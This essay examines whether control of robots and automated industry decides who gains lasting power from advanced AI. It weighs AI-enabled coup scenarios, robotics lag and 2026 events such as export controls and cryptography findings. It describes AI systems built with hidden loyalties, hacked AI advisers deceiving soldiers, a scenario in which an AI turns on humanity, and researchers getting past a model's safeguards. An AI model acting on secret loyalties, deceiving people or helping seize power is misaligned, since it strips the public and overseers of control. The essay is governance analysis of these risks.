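# Whether control of robots and automated industry decides who gains lasting power from AI

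## How AI could concentrate power, and why robots may matter

Advanced artificial intelligence could let a very small number of people take far more power than anyone holds today, and keep it. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies should direct and limit AI, have described several ways this might happen, most of which start with frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models. A rival view centers on the gate claim, that nobody can turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance before controlling large-scale physical automation. Physical automation means machines that manufacture, build, transport or fight without human hands, whether or not they look like people.

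If software is enough to gain lasting power, the danger comes mainly from whoever trains the best model. If the gate claim is right, the owners of factories, supply lines and weapons keep their influence until these can run without people. Until then, a developer with a very capable model but no factories still has to bargain with them.

### Why rulers need other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the basic argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which gives each group some hold over them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak an illegal order, and workers can strike. A dictator's inner circle can also desert or overthrow their leader, as Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

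Anyone who runs a large project also has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less.

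AI could remove much of this dependence. A ruler who replaced analysts, police and infantry with AI systems would no longer have to win those people over, and the systems might obey one person more reliably than human staff ever have. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, worries about too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people might run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

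Software alone can replace only some of these people, though. A model in a data centre can draft regulations, sift intercepted messages or plan an election campaign, but it can't guard a ministry or pour concrete. Replacing soldiers and manual workers takes robots, and the Forethought researchers assume AI that does physical as well as cognitive work. Much of the dispute over the gate claim is about how far someone could concentrate power before such AI exists.

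### Who could stage an AI-enabled coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes a government by relying on AI instead of human supporters. Forethought considers three groups most likely to attempt one. Leaders of frontier AI projects decide how their staff train the models and who can use them. Heads of state lawfully direct the executive and often the armed forces, so they can insist that government systems obey them. Military officials choose and command the weapons.

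Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also name three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where the head of an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person. The second is secret loyalty, where someone, most likely an executive at an AI project, builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other institutions then adopt. The third is exclusive access, where a few people keep sole access to AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

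These routes to power can reinforce one another. A chief executive whose research staff consists of obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation could do the same to its successors, until secretly loyal systems are working inside the army. But AI loyalty, whether open or secret, gives someone power only once powerful institutions use AI. A developer could have exclusive access to advanced AI before armies or factories have changed at all, which is why such access is so central to software-first accounts.

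In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranks AI companies, his own industry, as the next tier of this risk after authoritarian governments. He points to one physical asset, the large data centres they control, and to three other advantages: the companies train the frontier models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of users every day.

### The software-focused stage model

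A stage model describes which actors are best placed to seize power at each successive level of AI capability. In the software-focused version, a developer automates AI research, pulls ahead of its rivals and then uses its lead to gain power.

AI has begun to automate part of its own development. Amodei wrote in 2026 that, in four years, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Once AI does the research that improves AI, its capabilities could grow rapidly, in what is called an intelligence explosion.

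MacAskill and Moorhouse give the arithmetic behind this expectation. In early 2025 they estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would increase the number of AI workers 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. If AI research effort matched the human total and those trends held, it would be about 24 times the human total a year later and nearly 580 times after two years.

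This process may not sustain itself. If one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only 1.5 times, progress jumps and then fades. Rapid progress lasts only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the record of past software mildly favours an accelerating loop, and they put the odds of one at roughly even.

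Progress this fast would turn small leads into large ones. The best-known account is AI 2027, a scenario by a team of forecasters in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding and then research. AI 2027 puts the pace of AI research at 4 times the ordinary rate with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher and 250 times with a superintelligent one. At 25 times the ordinary rate, a three-month lead equals more than six years of ordinary research. The public also sees new models months after the company does, so outsiders might not know how large the gap had become.

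The scenario deliberately gives robots little part up to this point. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, says sceptics expect factory build times and regulation to slow everything down. He answers that smarter researchers can get more out of the chips they already have, so the intelligence explosion finishes before it runs into most of those obstacles. The result is a data centre full of superintelligences "in a world which is otherwise unchanged".

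The model is vaguest about how the lead turns into power. 80,000 Hours describes three routes that could reinforce each other: seizing an institution, growing rich enough to bypass institutions, and eroding the public's ability to understand events and organise. Its illustrative story relies mostly on the last two. A fictional company, Apex AI, automates research in 2029, and the US government, afraid that China will use its industrial base to overtake America, merges the country's AI projects under a council. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's advisers, data analysis and security systems. By 2035 its executives could seize control but don't need to, because their AI systems already shape every decision. The story includes no robot army, but China's factories matter in it because fear of them prompts the merger.

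AI 2027 has two endings, which differ in how much robots matter to gaining power. In one, a small committee of company leaders and officials controls the superintelligence and gains power over humanity's future largely through the quality of the AI's advice. In the other, the AI turns on people, but only after the United States has built enough robots for it to manage without them. So even in a scenario that puts software first, robots are something like a precondition for taking power, at least for an AI that means to do without humans.

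### Industrial explosion and robotics lag

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, examines what could happen in physical industry after AI advances in the data centre. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output once automated factories can build more automated factories. More plausibly, machines across a network of plants would make parts for other machines, so that the network as a whole could reproduce everything in it without any single robot having to copy itself.

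Davidson and Hadshar expect this to come in phases. In the first, people would do physical work under detailed, real-time instruction from AI, for instance through a phone that films the job. This could start early because it needs no new robots. Fully autonomous factories would follow as robots improved, and the stock of machines would at first double in perhaps a year. Manufacturing by machines on a very small scale would come much later.

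Those autonomous factories would have to wait out the robotics lag, the time between AI matching people at cognitive work and machines matching them at physical work on a large scale. Nobody knows how long it will last. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives two estimates for a related milestone, the point at which AI could maintain and expand its own physical base with no people left. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median guess is fifty. *Physical AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, casts doubt on whether AI progress will carry over quickly to robots.

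### Three prizes

"Taking power" can mean several things, and they need very different amounts of machinery.

At the smallest scale, a group could use AI to seize one government. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which succeeded with just a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. Mature democracies have had almost none, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An AI-enabled coup might need only a modest automated force, or perhaps none if the plotters could deceive or persuade enough people.

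Controlling one government would not give a group control of the world. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company as much as 1%, so defeating rival states would bring more power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to permit complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that such a lead depends on the period, since a technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a state that could ruin its rivals but not survive their retaliation would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

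Another way to gain power is to outproduce the world by owning so much automated industry that nobody else's output matters much. This plainly needs more machinery than the other ways. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an economic lead that feedback widens until rivals cannot catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the OpenBrain scenario, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will gain unheard-of economic and military advantages.

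Forethought's researchers fear that a coup in the country with the best AI could end in control of the whole world, if rapid AI development gave that country a big enough lead. This complicates any test of the claim that control of robots and automated industry decides who gains lasting power. A coup carried out with software alone would not refute the claim, because the claim concerns lasting dominance. But the coup would give its leaders an army and an industrial economy that still depended on people, and the leaders would have to keep those people obedient until machines could replace them.

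### The gate claim as five premises

The claim is easier to test in parts:

1. Lasting dominance needs physical output and physical force that software cannot supply.
2. Robots and other physical automation arrive well after AI that matches people at cognitive work.
3. In the meantime the physical base belongs to others, and a leader in AI cannot quickly buy or copy it.
4. Automated force removes a ruler's need for human cooperation.
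5. Automated industry compounds, so a lead in it grows.

Robots and automated industry are necessary for lasting power only if holding it takes physical output and force that people won't supply. If software and willing human workers could secure permanent rule, robots would be useful but not necessary. The lag between cognitive AI and capable robots determines whether this requirement delays anyone. If the robots came only a few months later, the developer with the best model might acquire them with little delay, and the requirement would be real but of little use in predicting who wins.

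The clash with the stage model is sharpest over ownership. Alexander expects superintelligences to get the factories they ask for, and notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. The premises about automated force and compounding industry concern what happens after the gate. They explain why large-scale automation would give its owner a permanent advantage, whereas owners of earlier machines such as tractors and tanks still depended on drivers and crews.

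Even with all five in place, control of automation is necessary but not sufficient. A state could own a great many robots and still lose to a rival with far better AI to run them. A looser version of the idea already circulates in Washington. The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026) argues that AI's decisive impact will come through robots that manufacture, move supplies and fight, and that China, which accounts for more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year, understands this better than the United States does. The gate claim requires much more than a lead in robotics, because Chinese factories, like everyone else's, still need people.

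## Whether power can be taken with software and human hands alone

The first premise, that software cannot supply the output and force that lasting dominance needs, is hard to dispute if read literally, because a person or machine has to carry the rifles and lay the cables. But people already do such work for pay, from conviction or out of fear, so the important question is how much of it a leader in AI could get them to do, and for how long.

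### Gates and multipliers

Physical automation could be a gate, meaning nobody can gain lasting dominance without it, or a multiplier, meaning it makes dominance easier but has substitutes. Which one it is depends on whether someone who lacks the machines could use something else, hire people to do the same work, or capture what they need from others. The answer may differ between actors. For example, a president who already commands an army needs robot soldiers much less than a software company does.

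Whether thinking can substitute for physical work is partly a matter of arithmetic. Imagine a developer with 100 units each of cognitive and physical work, and a state with 1,000 units of each. An intelligence explosion multiplies the developer's cognitive work by 100 and later by 1,000, while its physical work stays at 100 units and the state doesn't change at all. The developer's output then depends on how the two kinds of work combine:

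| How the two kinds of work combine | Developer at the start | Cognitive work × 100 | Cognitive work × 1,000 | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scarcer kind sets output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Weak substitution (harmonic mean) | 100 | 198 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Strong substitution (square root of the product) | 100 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 1,000 |

In the top row, every product takes one unit of each kind of work, so a plan with no one to carry it out adds nothing. In the bottom row, better designs save labour and better schedules keep machines busy, so the developer can match the state without adding any physical labour. In the middle row, thinking replaces some physical work but can't take the developer past 200 units, which shows that physical work can limit output even where some substitution is possible. The numbers are invented, and different tasks belong in different rows, since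 drafting regulations takes almost no physical work and occupying a city takes a great deal.

Even in the strictest case, the developer can make up for a shortage of physical work by hiring people. With 10,000 units of cognitive work and enough money to hire 900 more units of physical work, it makes 1,000 units, as much as the state. But it then depends on workers who can leave or ask for more. Capturing an institution creates the same dependence as long as people staff it. Taking over machines that others have deployed would avoid this dependence, which is one reason automated weapons matter so much to the later premises.

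### Routes that need no robots

The purest software route to power is to out-argue and outmanoeuvre everyone else. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that someone with an overwhelming advantage in AI labour could persuade others to give up power, but treats this as more speculative than an automated military coup. It also notes that very good AI doesn't automatically put its owner in charge, because powerful people will fight to stay powerful.

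Politicians probably gain more than developers from using AI for persuasion and strategy. A candidate with the world's best AI strategist can win an election, whereas a chief executive needs somebody in office to cooperate. The winner would probably control only one government. Taking power worldwide would require persuading foreign governments too, many of which would have their own AI advisers. The winner would also need voters, officials and soldiers to stay persuaded.

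A head of state can use AI to weaken the legal checks on the office from inside, which is known as backsliding. Forethought lists several ways AI could help before any army automates. Governments rarely use some of their legal powers in full because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader watch more people and prosecute opponents selectively. Replacing officials with loyal AI systems would matter most in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. Governments funded mainly by natural resources are often less accountable to their citizens, and the same might happen to a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies.

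One of Forethought's scenarios combines these. A head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency and keeps personal access to its best systems. His party wins landslides with finely tuned messages. His AI systems carry out a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, and he blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. He needs no robots, but police officers would have to make the arrests and soldiers would have to stay in their barracks. This route favours incumbents, and it too gives control of only one government. 80,000 Hours notes that democracies seldom slide all the way to dictatorship, so the scenario depends on AI making a rare event much easier.

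Cyber offence favours whoever has sole access to the best hacking systems, which could be a developer, an intelligence agency or a few officers with the right clearances. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. Some officers hack it, and every copy tells the people it advises that a coup has broad support and has in effect already happened. Coups often succeed because potential opponents believe they have already lost. In the scenario, the plotters then use human troops to take the government buildings.

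A group that took power by deceiving soldiers with a false message could struggle to keep it, since soldiers who stood aside may change their minds when they learn the truth. Hackers could steal a foreign country's secrets and disrupt its services, but somebody would still have to occupy its territory.

The remaining route is to pay people. This favours developers and other rich companies, and it is the only one of the four routes that leads directly towards outproducing the world. A wealthy group could hire builders, guards and lobbyists, and people who would never knowingly join a coup might carry out small parts of one if nobody saw the whole plan. But the group can hire people only while they accept its money and courts enforce its contracts. A government can also freeze a company's accounts, so until the company can protect its own property, it depends on the state as well as on its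 workers.

It is uncertain how much a superhuman strategist or hacker could achieve by any of these means, because the evidence is more argument and scenarios than measurement. Even if they work, all four leave the winner dependent on people. Whether that prevents lasting rule depends on what the winner wants to rule. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 with human soldiers and informers. AI surveillance could help such a ruler catch plots early and make it dangerous to organise a refusal to obey. Robots therefore seem helpful but not necessary for lasting rule of a single country.

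Defenders of the premise can reply that dictatorships that rely on people stay vulnerable to succession fights and to their own security chiefs. Forethought expects that a coup leader could later replace even close allies with AI systems and might then rule indefinitely. This is a good reason to think robots would make a dictatorship more secure, but it doesn't show that a dictatorship without them must fall.

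The premise that lasting power depends on controlling robots and automated industry is stronger for world domination than for taking power in one country. A ruler would need foreign soldiers and workers to obey, or enough force to make them, and rival states would still have their armies and nuclear weapons after the ruler won an election at home.

### AI-directed human labour

Davidson and Hadshar, in their Forethought paper on the industrial explosion, estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold, even though outproducing the world seems the route to power least suited to human labour. AI would instruct each worker, use data from workers' phones and other sensors to improve whole factories, and coordinate people in different places on complicated projects, changing the plan as they worked.

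The estimate multiplies three factors:

- More productive workers would roughly double output. Davidson and Hadshar cite the pay of American labourers, which runs from $13 to $26 an hour, and studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker.
- Better-run organisations would roughly triple it, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
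- More manual workers would double it again, as people whose cognitive work AI had replaced moved into physical jobs.

The product is 12, which the paper rounds to 10. The paper says AI might help people outperform today's best workers, which would raise the figure, and it describes itself as a rough research note.

The wage evidence is weak because pay varies with region, experience and bargaining power as well as output, and the top of the pay range is only a third above its midpoint. The studies within firms are better evidence, but a factor of 2 is at the upper end of their range and would apply only if the average worker could reach it. Good firms outperform average ones partly because of their equipment or products, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Good firms may also employ better workers, in which case the first two factors both include some of the same advantage.

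The third factor has a different problem, which is that doubling the number of people in a factory doesn't double its output if they have to share the same machines and supply of steel. Productive capital, meaning the factories, machines, power plants, vehicles and structures used to make goods, would have to grow too. People can build more of it, but that takes time. If only half of each gain were achieved, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would grow 4.5-fold instead of tenfold.

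Even the lower figure is a problem for the gate claim. Suppose a country with a quarter of world income, about the most any country has today, increases its output while everyone else's stays the same. If its output tripled, it would match the rest of the world combined. At 4.5 times its current output, it would produce 60% of the world total, and at ten times, 77%. A company with 1% of world income would reach only about 9% after a tenfold rise. So this route favours large states with large workforces, and a developer could follow it only by hiring or governing a substantial part of a country.

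The calculation makes two assumptions in the country's favor, that all income comes from physical production and that no rival adopts the same methods. Rivals would need little more than phones, willing workers and a comparable model to start, so the country's lead might last only as long as its lead in software.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the gain to happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently. They think demand for more physical work would then push industry towards robots. A country could use its temporary surge to build automated factories before its rivals do, in which case human workers would speed up physical automation rather than replace it.

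The workers would keep some power in the meantime, though probably less than workers have now. People who had lost office jobs would badly need manual ones, and an AI that explained every step would make each person easier to replace. An employer could also use the phones that film the work to detect a coming strike. But if most of the workforce refused to work anyway, production would stop, and a ruler without robots would have to bargain with the workers or get other people to help force them back.

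### The export controls of June 2026

The US government tested its power over a leading developer in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to both.

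According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of the company's models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. Amazon was also Anthropic's main supplier of cloud computing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws, but complied. Although private investors valued the company at roughly $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026), it still went through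 weeks of negotiation.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, with Mythos limited to approved American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with technical staff and significant computing power for government testing.

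A developer near the front of the field therefore complied with a letter from the government. This counts against any version of the stage model in which a software lead quickly frees a company from its government. It is much weaker evidence that control of factories or robots decides who gains lasting power, because officials used only legal authority. That authority depended on people and physical assets within the government's reach, but it would have worked just as well on a company that owned many factories.

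Anthropic wasn't trying to seize power, and it had good commercial reasons to settle. A developer with a far larger lead might hide its best model or defy the order, and we can't tell from the June episode who would win. The controls also restricted access to the models but left them in Anthropic's possession. By the company's account of the terms, its American employees could have kept using them. Such an order would have slowed the internal research that the stage model depends on, because it excluded foreign staff, but it would not have ended that research.

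The presidency may have gained the most. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request, and officials reportedly cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president took control of frontier releases without explicit authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes an involuntary approval system, even though the June 2 executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

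The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one party's national committee the newest models before an election and deny them to the other. Its analysis gives no evidence that this has happened, but it describes how a head of state could use the law to gain an advantage in AI without training a model, then use that advantage for the kind of democratic backsliding that needs no robots. June's events fit the prediction that states keep their power over developers. They also give some support to the view that software could help a head of state take more power.

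### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A stronger test of software alone came six months later. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them separately in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Cryptography protects bank logins and private messages and helps secure electricity grids, so a secret way to break it could be very useful to anyone planning to seize power.

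Both companies told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. On December 2 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The quantum-resistant standards use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses.

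Outsiders found it hard to judge how serious this was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to interpret the warnings and Bitcoin's price plunged. That supports one part of the software-first account, in which a few people inside a company know about a capability well before everyone else. The companies needed data centres to make these discoveries, but no factories or weapons, and the results changed the plans of the world's most powerful government.

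The same case suggests how quickly such an advantage can fade. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so neither could count on being the only one to know, and they warn in their statement that American labs are not the only research labs. Anthropic and OpenAI also now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. An attacker loses a target each time an organisation makes the switch, but slow organisations will stay exposed for longer, so the advantage would shrink gradually.

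Suppose instead that one developer had found a cryptographic flaw alone, kept quiet and turned it into a practical attack. It might have read its opponents' messages and impersonated officials, which would have helped with both the political and the cyber routes to a coup. It would then have had to use that information to make people obey it before anyone noticed the intrusions or replaced the cryptography. Unless it could seize automated weapons, it would have needed human soldiers and officials to obey it, and some of them would have learned how it had deceived them.

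The December disclosures don't show how far such a plot could get. Neither company has publicly demonstrated a working attack, and both say the public is in no immediate danger. The companies also didn't try to keep the discoveries for themselves. They consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and the government gained time to repair its own networks before foreign states knew what was wrong. It may also have gained a chance to spy on those states' networks.

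## How far robots lag behind software

The second premise is that robots arrive well after AI that matches people at cognitive work. The longer that delay, the longer a leader in AI has to rely on human soldiers and workers. A ten-year delay would give rivals time to copy the model and governments time to take control of it.

The robotics lag is easier to estimate in three parts. The capability lag lasts until a machine can do a task reliably. The production lag lasts until factories have built enough of these machines to matter. The deployment lag lasts until owners, regulators and the public trust them with real work. All three can overlap, since a company can build a factory while its engineers are still fixing the robot's hands. Some lags also constrain certain people less than others do. A dictator can ignore a safety regulator, for example, but still needs robots whose gears don't wear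 out too quickly.

### How robots learn physical tasks

For decades, engineers programmed every movement of an industrial arm in advance, which works well when identical parts arrive in identical positions. Many newer robots instead run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands many times a second. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, which can already tell a mug from a bowl but still has to learn how to pick either one up.

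Much of that learning comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the network until it can predict the person's next command from the robot's current view. But small mistakes build up. If a gripper reaching for a mug drifts a centimetre off course, the camera view differs slightly from anything in the demonstrations, so the next command is a little worse, and eventually the gripper misses the mug. Developers therefore also need recordings of people correcting the robot's mistakes.

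Videos of people at work are plentiful, but a video of someone tightening a bolt doesn't record how hard they twisted, and a human hand moves differently from a steel gripper. In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. But according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), simulations often miss the complexity of physical settings and favour situations they were prepared for, so engineers have to calibrate them against a lot of real data.

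Reinforcement learning lets a robot, real or simulated, improve by trial and error, with a reward for each success. The method suits software very well because a program can check the answer and restart from exactly the same point. If a physical robot learning to tidy a shelf drops a jar, its trainers have to clean up before the next attempt. Someone also has to decide what counts as a tidy shelf.

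The main shortage is data. The Stanford review puts the training text of one large language model at 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest robot dataset it lists has about a million episodes, each a recording of one complete task. A person reading that much text nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 86,000 years. If each episode lasts a minute, the same person could watch all the robot data in under two years. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because a minute of video and joint readings holds more raw information than a minute of reading, but the gap is still very large.

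Computing power holds robotics back less than a lack of training data does. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robot manipulation train on roughly 1% of the compute that frontier models use in other fields. A developer with a big data centre could train a much larger robot model quite soon if it had enough data.

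One way to get the data is to build the robots first. Tesla has no fleet of working humanoids to learn from, as it does with cars, so it plans to make 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). If 10,000 robots each repeated a one-minute task, they would record a million attempts in an hour and forty minutes. A model would learn less from a million attempts in one building than from a million in different workplaces, but a large fleet could end the shortage of raw data. How far robots lag behind software therefore depends partly on whether somebody will pay to build thousands of robots that aren't yet good enough to sell.

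### What robots can do in 2026

Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Stanford review rates some humanoids as ready for simple assembly and inspection where they meet only objects and other machines. It rates them as close to the dexterity needed to work near trained staff, but much further from that needed in homes, shops and eldercare. This ranking may be generous, because the review adapted it from Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids.

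Several manufacturers have moved their robots from the laboratory to the factory floor. In March 2026 the Chinese company Galbot announced a successful test on the production lines of CATL, a battery maker. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence that Galbot's robots adapt quickly to unfamiliar surroundings. It also describes groups of robots from AgiBot, another Chinese company, working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. But Counterpoint, a market research firm, gives no success rate, working speed or number of human interventions for any of these robots, so it is unclear how well Galbot's robots had to perform for the test to count as successful.

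Wang (2026), an analyst at the rival firm Interact Analysis, is much less impressed. *Humanoid robot production surges* reports that most real-world projects at the end of 2025 were small trials, and that most of those hadn't got past short demonstrations and controlled operation. Wang thinks humanoids can't yet combine working without human help, working well enough to repay their cost, and switching between several kinds of task. The firm observed robots in the field and found them too slow and unreliable to pay for themselves.

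In October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's Optimus robot still needed better AI, better mechanical design and more durability, including some assurance that it wouldn't wear out after a month of use. He also said that many humanoid demonstrations only run scripted routines that would fail in the real world. The admission about durability is the more useful evidence, because Musk has an interest in belittling competitors' robots but none in exaggerating the faults of Tesla's own.

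### Comparing robots with software

Progress in software is much better measured. METR tests AI models on tasks that skilled people have also done, then reports a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

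Long time horizons are hard to estimate precisely even for software. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for an earlier model had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test suite had few very long tasks, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The models are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

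Everyday work seems even harder for AI models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. So software's lead over robots may be smaller in ordinary jobs than the 27-hour figure suggests, though it is still large.

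Comparing a 27-hour horizon on software tasks with a robot's success rate at folding shirts doesn't show how many years robots lag behind. Human working time is a fair guide to the difficulty of a programming task but a poor one for physical work. Pulling keys out of a pocket takes a person two seconds but is hard for a robot, while a welding arm can repeat the same movements all day. A robot's performance also depends on its surroundings. A robot that does well in its training kitchen may fail in another with different lighting and drawers, whereas a coding test is identical every time.

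Failure is also a bigger problem for robots than for software. A programmer can run a model several times and keep the version that passes the tests, so a model that succeeds half the time is already valuable, but a robot that drops half the plates is worse than no robot. The problem grows with the length of the job because each step is another chance to fail. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 82% of the time.

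To see how reliable a factory robot would need to be, suppose it attempts a one-minute task 1,200 times in a 20-hour day, and a human attendant takes five minutes to fix each failure.

| Success rate per attempt | Failures per robot per day | Robots that one attendant on duty can cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60 | 4 |
| 99% | 12 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 200 |

At 99%, one person could look after 20 robots, which would transform the business, but the factory would still stop if the attendants walked out. Robots are likely to become profitable well before they free anyone from depending on people, and the gate claim depends on the later date.

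### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) counted about 16,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025. Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 produced that year, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. In December 2026, Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported Counterpoint's latest count of more than 38,000 shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third. Manufacturers, most of them Chinese, now ship about as many in three months as were installed in all of 2025.

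Sources disagree on how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) takes its figure, the highest, from a report by another Chinese industry body. The counts may differ partly because some robots have wheels instead of legs, and not everyone may count those as humanoids. The two highest counts also come from industry bodies, which have a reason to make the industry look big. But even the highest count is small compared with the 13 million people who work in American manufacturing alone, so the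 disagreement hardly affects how far robots lag behind software.

Few of these robots replace workers. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% went to service work such as greeting and guiding customers. Manufacturing received 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

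The pattern was similar in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* attributes 26% of that year's sales revenue to entertainment, 22% to data production and 17% to manufacturing. Wang uses a stricter definition of work and estimates that only about 10% of the robots made in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in pilots supported by government subsidies, strategic investors or suppliers. Li (2026) also reports in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that production has exceeded proven demand.

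Shipments are therefore a better measure of how fast the industry can grow than of how much human labour robots can replace. Counterpoint projects that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 robots in 2026, about three times the 2025 total, and they would pass that even if they shipped fewer in the last quarter than in the third. Companies buy only a small number of robots to produce training data, but these may have a disproportionate effect if they relieve the data shortage.

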